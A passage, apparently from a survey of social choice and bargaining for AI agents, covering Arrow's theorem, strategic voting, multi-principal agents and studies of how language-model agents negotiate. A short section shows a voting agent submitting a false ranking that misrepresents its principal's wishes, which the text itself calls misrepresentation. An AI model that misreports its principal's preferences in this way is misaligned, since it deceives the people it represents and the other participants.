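In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. Suppose a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options, with ties allowed. No rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
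- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

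Head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, as the example of the three calendar agents showed. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. A dictatorship meets all four conditions other than non-dictatorship, so a system can avoid Arrow's problem by letting one "leader" agent decide, but it then ignores every other agent's preferences.

One way out is to give up unrestricted domain, because real preferences often have a pattern. Suppose three agents must agree on the length of a meeting, and each has a favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. Such preferences are single-peaked. If the favourites are 30, 60 and 90 minutes, then 60 beats each of the others in a majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle and the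 median voter's favourite always wins. Preferences over prices, budgets and temperatures are often single-peaked. The cyclic preferences of Asha, Ben and Carla are not single-peaked in any order of the days, because each day is somebody's last choice, and single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle one last.

Another way out is to use utilities instead of rankings and compare one person's utilities with another's, as the utilitarian and egalitarian rules do. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities do not help without such comparisons. The Nash bargaining solution avoids these comparisons, but it violates independence because it uses everyone's utility at the disagreement point to rank any two agreements.

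Grades are a more modest addition. If an odd number of agents grade each day as excellent, acceptable or poor, the group can rank the days by their median grades. This method meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out. Median grading works only if "acceptable" means the same thing to every agent, and nothing guarantees that for agents built on different models.

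Maximal lotteries avoid the theorem by giving up the demand for a ranking, since they produce only a set of probabilities.

### Why honest voting is not always the best strategy

Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but in practice each agent chooses what to report. Suppose three agents use the Borda count with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two of them rank Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday, and the third ranks Tuesday, Monday, Wednesday, Friday. If all three report honestly, Monday beats Tuesday by 8 points to 7. If the third agent instead reports Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday, Monday, then Monday loses 2 points and Tuesday wins 7 to 6.

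The example also shows why the Borda count violates independence. The third agent ranks Tuesday above Monday on both of its ballots, and the other agents don't change theirs, yet the group's ranking of the two days reverses.

The trick can fail if the others expect it. If one of them moves Tuesday to the bottom of its ballot, Monday wins again, by 6 points to 5. If both do so, Monday ties with Wednesday at 6, and the group might meet on Wednesday, which nobody sincerely ranked above third. When critics raised the problem, Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was intended for honest people.

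Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no change to the points would fix this. Their theorem covers every voting rule that accepts any combination of rankings, always names exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, it is not strategy-proof, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by reporting a false ranking.

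Each way around the theorem relaxes one of its assumptions. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, but whoever chooses the two options may have as much power as whoever orders the votes in a cycle. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the median request is strategy-proof. If two agents ask for meetings of 30 and 60 minutes, a third that wants 90 gains nothing by asking for 180, because the median is 60 either way. Some auctions use payments as another way around the theorem.

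Some lotteries can help too. If the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, every agent should name its true favourite, but a compromise that everyone ranks second can never win. Maximal lotteries give compromises a chance, but agents can manipulate them. Suppose that in the cycle, Monday is worth 10 to Asha, Tuesday 9 and Thursday 1. If her agent reports this ranking truthfully, each day has an equal chance, which is worth about 6.7 to her on average. If it claims that she likes Tuesday best and Monday second, Tuesday becomes the Condorcet winner and she gets 9 for certain.

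For certain voting rules, working out the best false ballot can take an impractical amount of computation as elections grow, and some researchers have hoped that this would prevent manipulation. This difficulty offers little protection in a small group of software agents. With four options there are only 24 strict rankings, and a program that knows the other ballots can try them all, so keeping those ballots secret is the stronger defence.

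Some strategic votes are harmless. The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish more deceptive tactics from voting for a compromise that the voter really prefers to the likely winner. When Carla's agent voted for Tuesday because Thursday couldn't win, it helped the group settle on her real second choice. But the agent that ranked Monday below Friday was misrepresenting what its principal wanted.

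### One agent with several principals

An agent may also have to serve several principals at once, as when a couple buys one household robot. The usual approach is to give each principal a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that this can be inefficient when the principals have different beliefs about the world.

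In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera and 10 per cent sure it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

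A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. If the weights are roughly equal, it cuts the cake in half whatever it sees, and if they are very unequal, it favours the same person every time. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto efficient only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

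Here P₁(observations) is the probability that principal 1's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 now expects from the action and what follows it. The terms for principal 2 are defined the same way. The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate that principal's utility, and gives more weight to the principal whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

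If the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Small differences in accuracy add up over repeated observations. If one principal assigns a 60 per cent chance to each event that occurs and the other assigns 40 per cent, equal weights become about 88 to 12 after five observations. If the two always assign the same probabilities, the weights never change, and the usual fixed-weight rule is correct.

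The shift results from a bet. Alice cares most about what happens if the cake looks red, because she thinks that is likely. Bob thinks it is unlikely, so he expects to lose little by giving up his claim in that case. If both principals would accept another such bet, the policy is not yet Pareto efficient.

But Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If the true chance of red is 50 per cent, each can expect only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from half a cake. Both do worse on average than they would with half a cake whenever the true chance is between one third and two thirds. Philosophers call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. Critch assumes that the principals know each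 other's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out some misunderstandings but not overconfidence. A designer who adopts the rule must accept that respecting people's beliefs may leave all of them worse off.

The formula also doesn't specify the starting weights, w₁ and w₂. Even a policy that ignores Bob from the beginning is Pareto efficient, so fairness depends on how the principals choose the weights, perhaps by a bargaining solution. Critch also notes that the agent would have to learn its principals' beliefs and utilities, which the principals might misreport to gain influence.

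### Votes among language-model agents

The theorems show what can go wrong with a voting rule, but not how learning-based agents behave when they use one. In an early experiment, *Roundtable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared six rules among three agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents had ten rounds to divide three goods that they valued differently. Under a unanimity rule they reached 48 per cent of the highest possible total utility, compared with 77 to 80 per cent under the other five rules. Unanimity led to more equal results, as the worst-off agent got on average 88 per cent as much utility as the best-off, compared with 58 to 67 per cent under the other rules. But under unanimity the total utility stayed the same from one round to the next 93 per cent of the time, so some of this equality may just reflect how rarely the agents agreed to change anything.

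Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, examined why agents agree so rarely under unanimity. Three copies of a model each represented a different group, with instructions to get that group the best payoff. One representative made the final offer and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff, the disagreement point.

Ali first compared majority and unanimity rules using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In 12 games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight available plans left all three groups better off than the fallback. Each game ran twice under each rule, once with the representatives' earlier messages visible and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both left all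 three groups better off. In six other games without conflict, both rules always led to the best plan.

Unanimity therefore protected the weakest group, but mostly by blocking deals. The two representatives who could make counter-offers never suggested the compromise, and the final proposer offered it only twice in 24 attempts. Ali then replayed the games up to the final offer, told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and instructed it to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the number of compromise offers rose from one to nine, though nobody voted on these offers.

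The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and only four plans. Before each offer, the representative whose group would lose under the proposer's favourite plan made a public request. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
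| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer ignored the request and offered plan 2. The requesting representative voted no, and everyone received the fallback. This was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because the proposer's group got 41 points instead of the 57 that plan 4 would have given it. The proposer could have avoided the mistake just by working out who would vote against plan 2.

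In the final experiment, two copies of the proposer played each of 60 games. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the last column of the table, the number of groups that would gain. Agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 of the 60 games without that number to 31 with it, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games only the copy with the number reached such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without it did.

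The voters did not cause the failures. They approved all 37 offers that would help everyone, and the representative facing a loss rejected all 83 others. In all 60 games, that representative had requested a plan that would help everyone. An earlier experiment with 60 different games had found an even larger rise, from 1 to 37, but there the number came with an extra reminder of the three-vote requirement, so Ali could not tell which had helped.

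The improvement only brought the model to about the level of chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would offer one of them in 30 of 60 games on average. The model did so in 31 games with the number in view. Without it, the model did much worse than chance, probably because it kept pursuing its own group's best payoff. A rule that automatically put the request to a vote would have offered a plan that helped everyone in all 60 games. Ali calculated both benchmarks from the payoffs and requests and did not hold votes under them.

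The number may therefore have corrected a bad habit without making the model better at predicting votes, since a proposer could succeed by picking any plan marked with a 3. The voting experiments with Qwen also tested only one model, which played all three roles. Plans needed unanimous approval, and everyone could see the payoffs. When payoffs are private, nobody can simply count the winners. Both of Ali's models date from 2025, and stronger ones may not need the help. Ali also designed each experiment in response to the previous one and did not adjust the statistics for all the comparisons made.

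Even so, the results support combining an aggregation rule with strategic reasoning. Requiring unanimity prevented the harmful deals, and a very simple piece of strategic information helped the proposer find acceptable ones.

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader combination for recommender systems. In a travel service, one agent would represent the traveller, another the hotels and restaurants, and others third parties such as local residents. Each would submit a ranked list of destinations, with its reasons where possible, and a voting rule would merge the lists. The possible rules include Borda, Copeland and two more Condorcet methods, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny's rule. Ranked Pairs accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements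 with the ballots. For the nine agents in the uneven cycle, both rules would rank Monday first, Tuesday second and Thursday third.

Forster and colleagues also plan to try a language model as a mediator, because a voting rule cannot take reasons into account. If residents object to visitors only in August, a mediator could suggest a visit in May. However, a mediator offers no formal guarantees. An earlier comparison that they cite found that mediation could favour marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tended to maximise total utility. The framework is still an untested design.

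Like the secret ballots in the calendar example, it hides each agent's preferences from the others, but no choice among these voting rules removes the incentive to misreport them. The designer must also decide how many agents each group gets. If residents have separate agents for noise, rents and pollution while hotels have only one, the residents cast three ballots to the hotels' one, and even a carefully chosen voting rule will favour them.

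## How well do learned agents bargain on their own?

Voting rules and solvers are worth adding to agents only if the agents bargain better with them than with a prompt and the model's training alone. Several large studies from 2026 measured how well agents bargain without them.

Bargaining can fail in several ways. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, so a sale creates a surplus of $40. If they don't reach a deal, they lose the whole surplus. If they settle at $98, they gain the full $40 but divide it unevenly, with only $2 going to the buyer. If they also bargain over a lock worth $5 to the seller and $20 to the buyer, and the seller keeps it, they miss out on $15 of surplus even though they reached a deal.

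### A real market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on trades of real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and no human could step in or approve a deal.

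Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In the one real run, which used only Opus, agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee the same snowboard he already owned. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

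People whose agents ran on Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than those whose agents ran on Haiku. Using the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One seller's agent sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price advantage may come from finding good opportunities rather than haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners.

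If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. So apart from any value in the extra deals, the better model mostly moved money from one user to another.

The people who lost out did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages alone are weak evidence, since a 2 and a 6 also average 4. But participants also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

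Tough instructions made little difference. Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices. After accounting for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent did not pay less. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

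### Missed deals

Simulations make missed deals easier to count, because the experimenter sets each side's limit and knows whether a deal was possible. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran 15,000 simulated negotiations for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Yale was still publicising the analysis in December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026), but the paper dates from April and its five models from 2025. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

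Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither side knew the other's price limit. A price acceptable to both sides existed for 400 of the products but not for the other 200. The seller posted a price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree.

When a deal was possible, the models reached one between 86 and 98 per cent of the time as buyers and between 92 and 96 per cent as sellers. Tougher bargainers did not close fewer deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then came down quickly. It had the highest deal rate in both roles. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and closed the fewest deals.

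Agents can also make the opposite mistake and accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. This was rare overall, but some models did it when selling to o3. In the 200 cases where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum 11.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5 per cent of the time. The models made these mistakes despite some help from Bergemann and colleagues' prompt, which recommended tactics such as an aggressive opening and told each agent to calculate its payoff before acting.

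More recent models do better still at simple haggling. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 12 of the 13 models closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed only 52 per cent. When no deal could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in fewer than 1 case in 500. By contrast, Bergemann and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which models often accepted offers that were plainly worse than their alternatives.

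But strong models still miss deals under other rules. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, some as recent as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price that they cannot revise. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

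The agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the other traders' values and costs ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew the exact figures. Sellers who could see how much buyers would pay asked for more, buyers offered less, and many bids fell short of the asking price. Agents running on xAI's Grok 4.7 dropped from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. These agents found the right partners but demanded too much from them, and had no second round in which to correct the mistake.

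### Unclaimed surplus

Every price between the two limits is efficient, so an experiment that looks for unclaimed surplus needs at least one more thing to negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supply contract in which a buyer and a seller bargain over the order quantity and the total payment. The quantity determines their joint profit, and the payment divides it between them. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is.

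The study covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Rubinstein's subgame-perfect equilibrium to bargaining with private information. In this equilibrium, each side acts on its beliefs about the other and updates them by the laws of probability as offers come in. For example, if a buyer turns down a large order, the seller should think weak demand more likely, but allow for the chance that the buyer is hiding strong demand.

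The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the maximum surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu shrank the surplus with each round of delay, as Rubinstein's model does, the agents lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the maximum surplus to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were assumed to be.

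That loss is partly hypothetical. Liang and Xu call it a stress test rather than an estimate of what time is worth. Delay would cost real money if a manager had to approve each offer or if the goods were losing value. Still, the comparison shows that explicit calculation has most to offer in this game by reducing delay, since the best models already find almost all the surplus but do so by trial and error.

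More capable models got better results, but not faster. The weakest tier captured 91.0 per cent of the surplus before the cost of delay and the strongest 98.9 per cent, though the strongest took 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. A simple program that checked the profit before signing would prevent these losses without any game theory.

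The near-perfect score depends on the problem being small and well described, since the prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and the probabilities of each level of demand. Erdogan and colleagues instead tested barter, in which two agents hold different amounts of two goods and each prefers the good that the other has more of. When each agent knew which good the other preferred, copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 per cent of the possible gains. Copies of two other recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, achieved only 72.1 and 68.9 per cent.

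More goods make the problem harder. GPT-5.1 achieved 97.2 per cent with two goods but 63.8 per cent in a set of markets with ten, where there are far more possible exchanges to consider. Its score with ten goods rose to 80.4 per cent when the agents were told each other's exact values, although a program that knew those values could calculate the best exchange directly.

With two goods, knowing each other's exact values sometimes reduced the agents' total gains. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one unit and got half of the possible gains. When each knew which good the other preferred, they swapped two for two and got all of the gains. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent used them to demand two units for one. This trade gave that agent more than the two-for-two swap, but it gave the other agent less and cut the total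 to three quarters of the maximum.

### Who gets the surplus

The division of the surplus varies far more than the deal rate. In the Yale tournament, o3 won 77.0 per cent of the surplus as a seller and DeepSeek-V3 won 49.6 per cent. For the bicycle, those shares correspond to prices of about $91 and $80. As buyers, o3 won 47.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 24.3 per cent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, it kept 11.6 per cent, or less than $5 of the bicycle's $40 surplus.

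TERMS-Bench measures the same skill against a fixed opponent. Each model played 1,800 negotiations against a program with a hidden price limit, a hidden level of urgency and a hidden attitude, which could be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A language model put the program's moves into words but had no influence on its prices. Because the program's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate how well the best possible strategy would do against it. These are some of the scores, with a missed deal counting as zero surplus:

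| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus won | Score relative to best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% | 59% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |
| Simple script | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |

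The script gives up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. All the models except GPT-4o-mini beat it, but even the best model fell about a quarter short of the best strategy. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals but won the second-smallest share. A high score is good for the agent's principal but doesn't measure fairness, since anything the agent wins beyond half comes out of the other side's.

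Part of the shortfall comes from how the models handle information. In each round, they reported their beliefs about the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Every model also won less when the opponent's messages gave real clues about its attitude than when they gave none. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

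Zhang and colleagues then told Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap to the best strategy, while telling it the traits themselves closed the gap completely. The model could bargain well when it knew the opponent's traits, but could not turn good probabilities into good offers. Such a model would therefore gain very little from a tool that only estimates the other side's limit, and would need a tool that also chooses the price.

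*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests bargaining as one part of running a business. Each of 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. They had to haggle with suppliers, about a quarter of whom were frauds, as well as set prices, ship orders and manage cash. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with 1,431,425 yuan on average, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profit was middling. Bargaining skill is evidently a small part of what makes a business agent profitable.

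The study also tested whether agents learn from earlier deals. The models made 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices over the year. Each had a permanent memory with room for 20 entries, where it could have kept notes on past prices. The model that improved most, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, comes from the same Alibaba team as the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

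### Do better models divide the surplus more evenly?

Better models miss fewer deals and leave less surplus unclaimed, at least when the problem is small and the agents can exchange several offers. However, they don't divide the surplus more evenly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared four models with human negotiators, reported that better models did not bargain better, but newer work contradicts this. *PieArena* (2026) puts the leading agents at the level of business-school students, and finds that adding reasoning steps around the model helps weaker models a lot and the leading ones much less.

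*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties and chose how to fund shared projects. More capable models created more value together, but they also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play happens among current leading models. Differences in ability mattered least in the treaty game.

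Capability is only one influence on how agents divide the surplus. When two copies of the same model negotiated the supply contract, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model was also the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27 per cent. Within one company, the more capable model did do better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent.

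Training can matter more than model size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained to bargain as a buyer. The model has 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 0.84 on a measure of how much of the available surplus the buyer wins, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. If one side can buy an agent like this and the other cannot, general progress in AI will not even out the result.

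Some instructions also matter, despite the result of Project Deal. In the supply-chain study, the patience announced for each side in the prompts explained 90 per cent of the variation in the division. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can tell its agent to act more patient than the firm is. They also cite a tournament of over 180,000 negotiations, run by MIT Sloan researchers, as evidence that the strategy in a prompt matters. A request to "negotiate hard" may be too vague to change much.

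Better strategic reasoning can even make a division more lopsided. In another game from Erdogan and colleagues, two agents take turns bargaining over a price, sending six messages in all. The last message can only accept or reject, so the agent that starts also makes the final offer. If both agents' limits are known, game theory predicts that the starter will take nearly everything, because the other agent gets nothing if it rejects that offer.

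Copies of Grok 4.7 came close to that prediction. They always reached a deal, and the seller got 98.7 per cent of the surplus when it started and 17.4 per cent when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus much more evenly over six messages, scoring 0.92 on a scale where an equal split scores 1. But when the game allowed only one offer, its score fell to 0.24, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.06 with one offer, equivalent to a split of more than 98 to 2. An agent with a solver would presumably make the same demands, so calculation alone will not produce fair divisions here.

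The results also depend on which agents everyone else uses. A model may have a high average score because it faced weak opponents that nobody would keep using. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues therefore analyse a meta-game in which each player chooses a language model to negotiate for it. They had models negotiate how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently, used the results to estimate what each choice earns against the others, and then looked for equilibria.

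The Yale figures give an example of such a game. If buyer and seller both use DeepSeek-V3, the buyer gets 48.5 per cent of the surplus. The buyer can raise its share to 61.8 per cent by switching to o3. That leaves the seller with 38.2 per cent, which it can raise to 67.7 per cent by switching too. The buyer then gets 32.3 per cent, well below its original share, although both sides now use the stronger model.

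## How can game-theoretic calculation be built into an agent?

Besides using a stronger model, developers can improve an agent's negotiating by adding explicit calculation to the model they have, and they have tried four main designs. A prompt can take the model through a game-theoretic argument. A separate solver can choose the moves and leave the model to write the messages. Training can reward the model for the deals it makes. Finally, a generative model can suggest a division to both sides, with a formula that pushes the suggestion towards the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains.

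| Design | Source of the utilities | What it computes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted workflow | The principal's values, plus guesses about the other side's | The best offer that the other side might find fair | Nothing, because the model can make a mistake at any step |
| Solver with a language model | A description of the game, or a model's rating of the conversation | An equilibrium or a best response | At most, a sound answer for the game as described |
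| Training on results | Price limits in simulated deals | Nothing explicit during a negotiation | Nothing about any single deal |
| Guided generative model | Both sides' stated values and fallback options | Utilities close to a fairness standard | Individual rationality, under certain conditions |

### Workflows in the prompt

*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents several workflows, which are fixed sequences of steps that a prompt makes the model follow before it acts. In games with known payoffs, the model looks for a move that is best whatever the other player does. If the players take turns, it starts from the last move and reasons backwards.

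Negotiation is harder because the other side's values are private. Hua and colleagues used a task called Deal or No Deal, in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each of them, but they value the items differently. Alice's workflow has four steps:

1. Treat every possible set of values for Bob as equally likely.
2. Among the divisions that might be envy-free, find the one worth most to Alice.
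3. Propose it, and stop if Bob accepts.
4. If Bob refuses, assume that he would envy Alice or is holding out for something better. Raise the probability of the values that would explain his refusal, and return to step 2.

For example, if Alice offers Bob only the balls and he refuses, it becomes less likely that he cares only about the balls. A short program could do this search exactly, but Hua and colleagues left it to the language model. They warn that the update assumes a rational opponent, so Bob could mislead Alice by refusing offers he likes.

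They tested the workflow on 44 difficult cases in which the players had similar values but an envy-free division existed. The best divisions gave the two players 12.48 points in total, and people had averaged 6.64. Two copies of Claude 3 Opus scored 5.70 without the workflow and 12.31 with it. GPT-4o rose from 7.14 to 12.18, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11.11 to 12.11.

When only one player used the workflow, the other player scored higher. This happened with all three models and in both roles. The workflow makes a player look for offers that the other side would find fair, and an opponent without it does not have to return the favour. But a player should care less about beating the opponent than about whether the workflow improves its own score:

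| Who uses the workflow | Claude 3 Opus (Alice, Bob) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.68, 3.02 | 5.55, 5.57 |
| Only Alice | 5.09, 5.53 | 4.88, 6.57 |
| Only Bob | 4.86, 4.57 | 6.39, 5.70 |
| Both | 5.82, 6.50 | 5.93, 6.16 |

With Opus, each player gains from the workflow whatever the other does. With Sonnet, Alice loses from it whatever Bob does, because the model already bargained well and the workflow mostly made it more generous. Some of these differences are small for a sample of 44 cases, but the pattern suggests that such a workflow helps weak negotiators most. Hua and colleagues left out o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, partly because of its cost and partly because it worked poorly with external workflows in preliminary tests. The large gains they reported in 2024 may therefore not carry over to current models.

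In a more recent test, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, each agent had to fill in a template before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. This made the individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. In general, the agreements depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what the two sides valued.

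### A solver that chooses and a model that writes

A solver can do the calculation instead of the language model. The best-known early example is Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Cicero coupled a language model with a planning module that proposed joint actions, and it reached human-level play. This design suits Diplomacy because the rules list every legal move on the board, which isn't true of an ordinary conversation.

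*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), by Gemp, Patel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats a conversation as a game whose moves are instructions to a language model. When trading fruit, an agent chooses one of four tones, such as assertive or submissive. When scheduling a meeting, it chooses which day to propose. In a debate, it chooses whether to appeal to logic, credibility or emotion.

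The language model writes a message that follows the instruction. Because the wording can vary, the game treats it as a chance event. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and estimates each side's payoff. The solver then works through the tree of possible conversations and gives each instruction a probability at each point. The agent picks an instruction according to these probabilities and adds it to its prompt.

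The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation. It plays the game against itself many times, measures how much more each alternative action would have earned at each decision, and shifts probability towards the better ones.

Gemp and colleagues tested the solver on 200 generated games of each type. When both players started with plain prompting, one player could gain an average of 0.106 in debates, where the payoff was 0 or 1, and about 0.04 in the other two games by switching to the solver's advice. When both players already followed the advice, one player could gain only 0.024 in debates and about 0.01 in the others by deviating. The advice was therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, though only among the instructions on the list and only if the model judged the payoffs correctly. The language model also had to carry out the instructions, and in debates a separate model recognised the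 intended style in 75 of 100 messages.

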